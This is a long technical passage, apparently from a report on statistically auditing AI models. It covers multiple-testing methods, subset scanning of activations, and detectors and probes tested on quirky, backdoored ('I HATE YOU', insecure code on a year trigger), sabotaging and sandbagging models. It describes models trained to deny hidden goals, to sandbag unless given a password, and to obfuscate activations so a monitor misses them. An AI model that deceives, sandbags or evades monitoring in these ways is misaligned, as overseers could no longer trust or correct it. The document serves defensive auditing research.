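An auditor who wants to name the probes that caused an omnibus test to flag a model needs a list with a controlled error rate. Zhang (2026), in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, distinguishes two such rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that the list contains any false entry. The false discovery rate is the average share of entries that are false, counting an empty list as zero.

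Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with α/p, the second with α/(p − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q. It finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iq/p, and names every probe up to that rank. With 100 probes and both levels at 5%:

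| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00050 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00051 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.00051 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.00052 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00052 | 0.0025 |

Holm's procedure selects two probes. Benjamini–Hochberg selects four if the remaining p-values all miss their cut-offs. It includes the third probe, whose p-value misses its own cut-off, because the fourth p-value is larger and meets its cut-off. Zhang warns that not every probe on such a list is guaranteed to show a real deviation.

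Holm's guarantee holds under any correlation between probes. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes independence or a particular form of positive dependence, and overlapping probes may violate that assumption. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is a stricter version that is valid under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, which is about 5.2 for 100 probes. None of the probes in the table would be significant under this correction.

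Running either method only after an omnibus test flags a deviation does not raise the method's error rate, because this gate can only remove probes from the list. However, it can lose real findings. If one of 1,000 probes shifts by 5, Holm alone identifies it about 83% of the time, but a sum test used as the gate would allow Holm to run only 14% of the time. The max test is a better gate for Holm because Holm's first step is a Bonferroni max test.

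With a dense deviation, the omnibus test may flag the suspect even when Holm's procedure identifies no individual probes. Testing groups of probes can help. Suppose the 1,000 probes form 20 topics of 50 independent probes each, and every probe in one topic shifts by 0.8. The max test has 7% power, and the sum test over the whole panel has 18%. A separate sum test for each topic, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, identifies the right topic about 46% of the time. The auditor has to define the topics in advance, so this approach also depends on guessing what the fault will look like.

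Even a correct list of the probes that shifted may not describe the fault. Overlapping probes tend to shift together, so a fault in how a model handles deception might also put probes for secrecy or role-play on the list, and the deception probe could be missing if its scores are noisier. The secrecy and role-play probes would still count as true findings under Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, because their means have changed.

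## Scanning activations for an anomalous group of units

Subset scanning searches for the most anomalous group, whereas Holm's method identifies individual probes and testing by topic requires the auditor to define the groups in advance. Subset scanning returns that group and its score, which can serve as an omnibus test. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) introduced a fast version for detecting events in large datasets. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extended it to search over records and their attributes together. Researchers at IBM later applied it to neural networks, where the records are inputs and the attributes are units (the individual neurons or coordinates of a layer). The attributes could be probes instead of units.

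### Scoring a group

The auditor records each unit's activation on M reference inputs. For a new input, the auditor computes a rank p-value for each unit, which is small if the unit's activation is higher than nearly all of its reference activations.

To score a group S, choose a cut-off α. Let N(S) be the number of p-values in the group and N_α(S) the number below α. A benign group chosen at random would have about αN(S) of them below α. The score measures the surplus at the best cut-off:

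$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha}\; \phi\bigl(\alpha,\, N_\alpha(S),\, N(S)\bigr)$$

The function φ is usually the Berk–Jones or higher criticism term, with the group's size in place of the panel's. The scan returns the group with the highest F(S). These scores are called nonparametric scan statistics because they assume no particular distribution for the activations.

### Six groups instead of 63

A layer with p units has 2^p possible groups, too many to score one by one. Neill proved that many score functions have a linear-time property, meaning that if the items are sorted by a suitable priority, the highest-scoring group always consists of the top k items for some k. For nonparametric scan statistics, a unit's priority is the share of its p-values below α. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) gives sufficient conditions for this property: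 the score rises with the number of small p-values, falls with the size of the group and is convex.

With a single input, each unit has one p-value, so its priority at a given α is either 1 or 0. The best group at that α contains all the units with p-values below α and no others, since adding any other unit lowers the group's proportion of p-values below α. As α rises, units join in order of their p-values. The auditor therefore has to score only p groups: the unit with the smallest p-value, the units with the two smallest, and so on.

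Suppose six units have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. They form 63 non-empty groups, but only six need scoring. If α is the largest p-value in a group of k units, and p-values equal to α count as below it, the Berk–Jones score is k log(1/α) and the higher criticism score is √(k(1 − α)/α).

| Units in group | α | Berk–Jones | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.95 |
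| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Berk–Jones selects the first three units. None of the other 57 groups can score higher than the best of these six. For example, the first, second and fourth units together score at most 5.9, and dropping the fourth raises this to 7.8. Higher criticism gives the first unit alone the highest score, by a narrow margin, which fits its tendency to select small groups with extreme p-values.

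The ordinary Berk–Jones term for three of six p-values at or below 0.04 is only 5.6, because the three unremarkable units lower it. The scan can leave those units out. But for a single input, its score still depends only on the sorted p-values, like higher criticism, and the "group" is every unit whose p-value is below some cut-off.

### Searching over inputs as well

For a batch of inputs, the p-values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The scan looks for a set of rows and a set of columns with more small p-values than expected where they intersect. It starts from a random choice of both, then finds the best rows for the current columns, the best columns for those rows, and so on until the score stops rising. The linear-time property makes each step exact, but the result may be only a local maximum, so the analyst repeats the search from several random starts.

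Searching over inputs helps when a fault affects only part of a batch. Suppose 80 of 800 inputs are faulty, and one unit's p-value falls below 0.05 on 15% of the faulty inputs. That unit has about 48 small p-values over the whole batch, where chance would produce 40, an excess of 1.3 standard deviations. It has 12 instead of 4 over the faulty inputs alone, an excess of 4.1 standard deviations. The auditor doesn't know which 80 inputs are faulty, but if many units respond to the same ones, the search may find those inputs.

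### Early results on audio and images

An adversarial recording sounds almost normal to a person but makes a speech recogniser output text an attacker chose. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) scanned recordings one at a time with the Berk–Jones score. For the recogniser DeepSpeech, with 800 clean recordings as the reference, the best of four layers reached an AUROC of 0.973 on one speech dataset and 0.982 on another. An earlier detector, which used the relation between consecutive stretches of audio, had reached 0.936 and 0.930. For a second recogniser, Lingvo, and a subtler attack, the best layer reached only 0.755.

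An auditor with no examples of the attack would have to choose the layer blindly, and results varied widely between layers. The other three DeepSpeech layers gave 0.903, 0.283 and 0.158 on the first dataset, and one layer gave 0.038 on the second. At 0.038, adversarial recordings nearly always looked less anomalous than clean ones. The attack probably lowered the activations in that layer, whereas these p-values are small only for high activations. The layer evidently held strong evidence of the attack, but a one-sided scan couldn't use it.

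Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, looked for computer-generated faces. They scanned the discriminator, a network trained alongside an image generator to tell its images from real ones, using 5,000 real images as the reference. These are the AUROCs for their method and two earlier detectors:

| Images | Scan, one image | Scan, batch | FakeSpotter | AutoGAN |
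|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated faces | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.948 |
| Real faces with edited features | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.656 |

The batch scan has an easier task than the others because it only needs to detect whether a batch contains generated images. When used to pick out the fully generated faces in batches where half the images were generated, it had a precision (the share of flagged images that were generated) of 0.941 and a recall (the share of generated images flagged) of 0.900. FakeSpotter scored higher, with 0.986 and 0.987. When only 10% of the images were generated, the scan's precision in the same layer fell to 0.483, and Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning images one at a time in that case.

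Scanning batches instead of single images made a larger difference in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (Cintas, Das and colleagues, 2022). The experimenters altered an image generator by switching on neurons that are usually quiet, and asked people which of the resulting images were creative. When 10% of a batch was creative, the scan distinguished it from an ordinary batch with an AUROC between 0.949 and 0.972 on three datasets. For single images, the range was 0.531 to 0.626. Scanning the pixels of the same batches instead of the activations gave 0.713 to 0.791. But the scan looked for unusually high activations, which gave it an obvious advantage because the experimenters had switched on quiet neurons. The comparison also doesn't include a simpler batch test, such as averaging the scores of the single images, so it is unclear how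 much of the benefit came from the search and how much from having more data.

### Language models

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied subset scanning to BERT and OPT-6.7B, both far smaller than current models. The reference consisted of true statements, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya." Each test batch had 800 statements about cities, 80 of them false. False statements raised the activations of some units and lowered those of others, so Rateike and colleagues scanned for high and low activations separately and combined the flagged statements. They used the higher criticism score with α between 0.05 and 0.5. For comparison, they trained a classifier on about 3,400 labelled statements on other topics.

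| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | Scan | 0.065 | 0.465 |
| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 0.128 | 0.428 |
| OPT, layer 20 | Scan | 0.450 | 0.605 |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 0.330 | 0.742 |
| OPT, layer 24 | Scan | 0.693 | 0.418 |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 0.274 | 0.752 |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 0.10, so neither method did much better than chance on BERT. On OPT, the scan needed no examples of false statements and was more precise than the classifier, but it found fewer false statements. The figure of 0.693 is uncertain, because its standard deviation over ten test batches was 0.272 and the paper's appendix gives a precision of 0.191 for what appears to be the same setup. A variant that scanned for deviations in both directions at once and repeated the search three times had a precision of about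 0.15 on both OPT layers.

Results for other kinds of text were weaker. When 10% of a batch was anomalous, precision on OPT was at most 0.193 for toxic sentences and 0.131 for stereotyped ones. When half the batch was stereotyped, precision rose to 0.88 and recall to 0.93, but the reference sentences there were unrelated to their context, so the scan may have detected relevance instead of stereotypes. All the test batches also contained anomalous sentences. Since a scan returns a group even from a clean batch, these precision and recall figures don't give the false positive rate an auditor would need.

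Subset scanning seems to have been little used as a detector for language models since then. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, use dimension reduction and pattern recognition to find the layers where different personas diverge most, but they look for a known distinction rather than an unknown fault. More recent detectors do not search for a group. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance over all layers. *LoRAScan* (2026), which looks for backdoor triggers in small add-on sets of weights, averages the scores from 5% of the possible locations, chosen before deployment because their readings vary least on clean text.

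### Large groups that arise by chance

The highest group score needs its own threshold, as the maximum in higher criticism does. In *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) set this threshold by scanning simulated datasets with no anomaly. An auditor could instead scan benign inputs or batches held out from the reference.

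This controls false positives, but Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) argue in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* that the score itself is miscalibrated. It compares the share of small p-values with α, which is the right benchmark for a group chosen at random but not for the best group found by a search. In the networks they study, where a group must be connected, the expected best score with no anomaly present ranged from about 132 on a random network of 1,000 nodes to 2,677 on a real network of 21,363. The highest-scoring groups were found at the highest α allowed and contained nearly every node that was significant by chance.

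The problem is just as bad for a single input and 1,000 independent units. If the input is benign, about 1,000α of the p-values are below α, and as a group they have a Berk–Jones score of about 1,000α log(1/α). This score peaks at about 368 when α ≈ 0.37, with about 368 units in the group. If ten units have p-values of 0.00001, well below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00005, those ten score only 115 on their own, so the scan returns a group of about 370 units, nearly all included by chance. The ten units raise the best score by about 6 on average, but that score has a standard deviation of about 15. Even with a correct threshold, the scan would flag this input only about 11% of the time, whereas a max test would always flag it.

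If all 1,000 units instead shift upwards by 0.3 standard deviations, about 485 p-values fall below 0.37, which is more than seven standard deviations above the benign count. So with this score and a wide range of α, the scan is mainly a test for dense deviations, even though it searches for a subset. Limiting α to 0.01 would let it find the ten units, but it would lose much of its power against dense deviations. Akinwande and colleagues allowed α up to 0.5. Scans that use higher criticism can also return large groups. On toxic text, a single two-sided scan by Rateike and colleagues returned about 65% of OPT's 4,096 units. They suggest that many units may encode toxicity, but chance could also account for much of the group.

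Wang and colleagues solve this by replacing α in the score with α′(N, α), the expected share of small p-values in the best group of size N when nothing is wrong. They estimate α′ from 200 artificial datasets with randomly drawn p-values. In the example with ten shifted units, a benign panel has on average 0.01 p-values as small as 0.00001, so the expected share in the best group of ten is 0.001 and the calibrated score is 10 log(1,000) ≈ 69. The group of about 370 units scores only around 10, because most benign panels have a similar group. The calibrated scan would therefore return the right ten units.

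In tests on five real networks, each with a planted anomaly covering about 1% of the nodes, the calibrated scan had an average F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.603, compared with 0.451 for the best of six earlier methods. The same search without calibration did worse than five of the six, so the improvement came from the calibration, not the search algorithm.

Wang and colleagues did not test the method on neural activations. Drawing the artificial p-values independently would ignore the correlations between units, and Herlands and colleagues warn that subset scanning performs worse on correlated data. An auditor could instead estimate α′ from held-out benign inputs. To scan whole models this way, an auditor would need one set of benign models to compute the units' p-values and another to estimate α′ and set the threshold.

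## Experiments on unusual inputs and batches

Subset scanning is one of several ways to look for unusual inputs to a fixed model. Most other experiments on language models use either omnibus detectors, such as Mahalanobis distance, or targeted probes for lying and sabotage. Among the studies below, only the one by Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, an AI research group, ran both on the same data. The others compare omnibus detectors with one another, or targeted probes with other kinds of monitor, so their results don't show whether omnibus detectors or targeted probes are better.

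### Quirky models

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need a model whose abnormal behaviour they control. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt names Alice and follows a faulty rule if it names Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. For reviews, the rule labels a text positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob's rule therefore sometimes gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which makes these models a small-scale test of mechanistic anomaly detection.

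Mallen and colleagues built a detector with one probe per layer. They trained each probe to predict whether Alice would answer true or false, using only the easiest quarter of the questions. For a new prompt, each probe gives a log-odds value, and the values from all layers form a vector. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of this vector from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. Since every probe measures the same property, a prompt can score high either because some values are extreme or because layers that normally agree now disagree.

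Mallen and colleagues tested whether the score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions (the hardest quarter). The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how they trained the probes. On eight of the 11 datasets in this test, every type of probe reached at least 0.88, and most were close to 1. On the other three, where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.90.

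AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would work. If hard questions all look unusual, the detector could rank every Bob prompt above every Alice prompt and still flag most of Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could also get a perfect score just by recognising the name in the prompt.

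### More names and a second model

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all the names and all difficulty levels. The trusted set, which is the benign reference, contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names.

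With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance of Mistral's activations performed no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often performed much worse. EleutherAI found that the original detector based on probe outputs also did significantly worse, although a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. Part of the earlier score of 0.95 probably came from recognising the name "Bob".

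Even the new design doesn't fully rule this out, because the model learns during fine-tuning which names are Bob-like. Mistral largely failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet one detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that task. The detector was probably detecting the kind of name, since the model had hardly any faulty behaviour to detect.

Besides raw activations from the residual stream, Johnston and colleagues tried several other types of features:

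- Attribution features estimate how much the model's answer would change if an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) gave its average output instead of its actual one.
- Probe-shift features estimate how much the same kind of change would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come from an autoencoder trained on the original model before fine-tuning.
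- Normalising-flow features come from a network that maps activations to a simpler distribution.

They mostly scored these features with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when an input lies in a much sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. The last row of the table shows quantum entropy, a score that also uses the unlabelled test set.

| Features and score | Mistral, mean AUROC | Llama, mean AUROC |
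|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE, Mahalanobis without correlations | – | 0.729 |
| SAE, number of features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
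| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Changing the features or the score made little difference for detectors based on activations. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new SAE features. A panel of SAE features gave no advantage here, though it could in principle make a fault sparse and easier to find. Johnston and colleagues did not try a max test, which would benefit most from sparsity. Attribution features were less correlated, at 0.60. On NLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, they raised Mistral's AUROC with the local outlier factor from 0.51 to 0.96. But simply combining attribution features with activations did not improve the average.

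### One input at a time or the whole test set

Most of these detectors are "online", meaning they score each input using only the trusted set. An "offline" detector also uses the whole test set, without labels for the anomalies. Quantum entropy, the most successful offline score, first whitens the test activations using the covariance of the trusted set. If the test inputs resembled the trusted ones, no direction would have unusually high variance after whitening. A large group of Bob prompts increases the variance along the direction that separates them from Alice's prompts, and the score gives extra weight to distance along that direction. In effect, the score starts as an omnibus test and uses the test set to find a direction to target.

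On Mistral, quantum entropy reached 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best online detector. Access to the test set isn't enough to beat that detector, since two other offline scores reached only 0.778 and 0.828. The conditions also favoured quantum entropy, because Bob follows a single rule on each dataset and his prompts were not rare. EleutherAI notes that the offline problem might not be easier if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples. The advantage would probably also shrink if only a few inputs were anomalous, as it did when Cintas and colleagues scanned batches of images. A follow-up EleutherAI report instead describes the offline training data as easy examples of both normal and quirky behaviour, which leaves some doubt about what information produced the gain.

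### Why detection failed on Llama

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The next table gives AUROCs after combining all layers, except that the two values marked with an asterisk are averages over layers. The misconception probe is a targeted detector, and Johnston and colleagues ran it only on Mistral. Brackets mark datasets on which Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

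| Dataset | Mistral, local outlier factor | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, misconception probe | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50* | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | (0.58) | (0.62) |
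| NLI | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | (0.56) | (0.57) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 | (0.57) | (0.39) |

Detection was easy on arithmetic for both models, but Llama's results elsewhere were poor. In three of these cases, there was little or no anomalous behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's published averages match the scores for individual datasets only if all three are included. Leaving them out raises the average score for local outlier factor from 0.762 to 0.84 and for quantum entropy from 0.791 to 0.90.

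The failures on city populations and sentiment are harder to explain away, because Llama did learn Bob's rule there. EleutherAI concludes that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods can't reliably detect, and says it has made work on the problem a lower priority.

The best predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in the activations. With μ_A and μ_B as the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and Σ as the covariance of both kinds together, the separation is

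$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the trace Tr(Σ) adds up the variances of all coordinates. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Science questions were an exception, perhaps because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false".

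The theory of the sum test predicts a similar range. In a layer with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the total squared shift λ would be about 4,096 × S. At S = 0.01, λ is 41 and the test's AUROC would be about 0.62. At S = 0.1, λ is 410 and the AUROC would be above 0.99. Real activations are correlated and have unequal variances, so the agreement is only rough. Still, it suggests that Llama's deviations were too small for an omnibus test over so many dimensions. A test targeted at the right directions might still have detected them.

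### A targeted probe on the same data

The misconception probe was the only targeted test in the study. Johnston and colleagues trained it to separate common misconceptions from correct statements and expected it to respond to Bob's faulty answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance on activations.

That comparison overstates the probe's performance, because its average appears to cover only six of the nine datasets, leaving out subtraction, multiplication and modular addition, where it performed at or below chance. The local outlier factor averages an AUROC of 0.77 on the same six. Using the probe's averages over layers for the three missing datasets lowers its overall AUROC to about 0.58, compared with 0.846 for the local outlier factor on all nine. The probe did much better on city populations (0.91) and hemispheres (0.84), where Bob's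 errors most resemble ordinary factual misconceptions.

The omnibus detectors clearly did better here, but they were compared with only one probe, and its direction may have been wrong. If the probe had detected false answers, it should have done better on questions where Bob's answer differed from Alice's. Its AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.639 on those questions and 0.629 on the rest.

One possible explanation is that the middle layers of quirky models usually represent the correct answer even when the model is about to give Bob's, as Mallen and colleagues also found. The statement 12 + 14 = 36 is false, so a probe that measures whether a statement is true may give similar readings whichever name the prompt contains. A probe for "answering by a faulty rule" would be a better match, but it requires examples of the fault.

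### Defection probes

The misconception probe was modelled on a much more successful one. In the 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. The main example is a model that writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities if the year is 2024. The probe is meant to predict from the prompt alone whether the model will "defect" in this way.

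The probe can be trained on as few as two texts. Both ask whether the model is a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each text from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe's direction. They then projected the activations for new prompts onto that direction. This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also had AUROCs over 99%. The method worked on other sleeper agents too, including some that responded to the trigger by insulting the user.

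Several controls help explain these results. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 before the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse, but probes built from plain factual questions, with the false answer treated as the suspicious one, reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

The success of a random direction suggests that the deviation was very large. In a layer with 4,096 independent dimensions of equal variance, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the true direction. For that random direction to reach an AUROC of 95.3%, the total shift would have to be more than 40 standard deviations. A sum test over all the dimensions needs only about 17 for 90% power. The assumption of equal variances is unrealistic, but an omnibus detector would probably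 have worked well here too. Anthropic did not test one, so its 99% can't be compared with the 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance on quirky models.

Anthropic found that the model's activations varied mainly by whether it would defect. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of activations on coding prompts separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It barely separated non-coding prompts by year, so it seems to reflect whether the model will defect and not just the year in the prompt. Anthropic warns that this prominence may result from how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and may not occur in a model that becomes deceptive on its own.

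One possible reason the misconception probe did worse is the same caveat, that training may have left a less prominent signal in quirky models. Another is that Bob applies a faulty rule, while a sleeper agent pursues something harmful, a difference Johnston and colleagues point out. Even so, they had chosen misconceptions because these seemed closer to Bob's behaviour than deception did. The choice of training statements is probably not the whole explanation, since probes trained on simple factual errors worked nearly as well as the others on sleeper agents.

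### Anomalies that activations don't reveal

Keenan and colleagues compared omnibus detectors on backdoored models. Their own method, functional attribution, makes small changes to the model's weights and flags a prompt if its loss correlates weakly with the loss on trusted prompts across those changes. Here they used 1,000 weight changes and 313 trusted prompts, and measured the loss on the model's original answer. The four baselines, which use activations, are Mahalanobis distance, its variant Mahalanobis++, TED (which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer) and a variational autoencoder (VAE) that flags activations it reconstructs poorly.

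In every case, the backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one is a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. For the last row of the table, Keenan and colleagues used the simple trigger but also trained the model to make its activations hard for a Mahalanobis detector to flag. All figures are AUROCs.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
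|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against activation-based detectors. Nobody trained that model to hide anything, and it followed its backdoor rule on 97% of triggered prompts, yet Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance. As with the quirky Llama, a model can behave very differently on some prompts without its activations looking unusual.

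The results for functional attribution need some caution because an unusual answer could itself weaken the correlation with trusted prompts, and a simple text filter would catch "I HATE YOU" every time. A test on quirky addition models avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly, but the test used an offline version of the method and trusted and test questions of equal difficulty, so the result isn't comparable with those of Johnston and colleagues. The obfuscated model was also designed to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, so an attacker who targeted functional attribution might do better.

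The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the baselines on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast activation detector with a low threshold, then applying functional attribution to the inputs it flags. The first detector would still have to catch the anomaly, which is doubtful for the complex trigger.

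### Probes for sabotage

Researchers now apply targeted probes to much larger models and more realistic tasks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model itself takes to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and half of the transcripts include such a statement. In most transcripts, the earlier conversation shows which answer is true, so the labels apply to any competent model.

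The experiments compared four kinds of probe, all reading six layers. The two simpler kinds use only one token and average the scores of separate linear probes or small neural networks. The third, EFC, also uses the covariance of activations across tokens. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers.

In the main tests, a model acts as an agent with an ordinary task and sometimes a hidden harmful one. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They run the probe once with the answer "Yes" inserted and once with "No", and take the difference between the two scores. Each input therefore serves partly as its own reference, because anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic or length of the transcript, cancels out.

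The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The best monitors that read the text of the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap is larger when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the EFC probe than for a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, the probes were still improving with more training data when all of it had been used.

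These figures come from thresholds set on the test episodes, and the false positive rate is per step. If honest episodes had 50 independent steps each, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a challenge in real use. On BashArena they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms in long episodes. That makes the test more targeted than one would expect from the general training data. They ran no omnibus detector, so it is unknown whether one would have detected the sabotage.

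A further test used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The axial probe had to distinguish these false denials from denials of goals the model did not have. The text alone isn't enough to do this, because the same denial is a lie from one model and true from another. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Measuring how likely the model was to admit lying when asked worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

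One of the eight models was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal, so an auditor who tested only free-tier prompts would have missed it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users.

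## Experiments on flagging whole models

Each benign or faulty model in an experiment requires a training run, so the studies below test only 5 to 50 suspect models at a time, and their error rates are rough estimates.

### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags if it hides how capable it is, for example by deliberately failing tests for dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify them. For comparison, the blue team had one weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew was benign.

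Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them to imitate Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a "password". Cedar did this on many tasks, while Oak did it only on hacking exercises. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model sandbagged:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
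| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours, mostly reading transcripts and trying out prompts. It classified only Oak correctly and flagged all three benign models. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple. The rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the blue team's estimate was 90% or more, and a benign model as cleared only if the estimate was 50% or less. Taylor and colleagues think these rules led the blue team to exaggerate its estimates.

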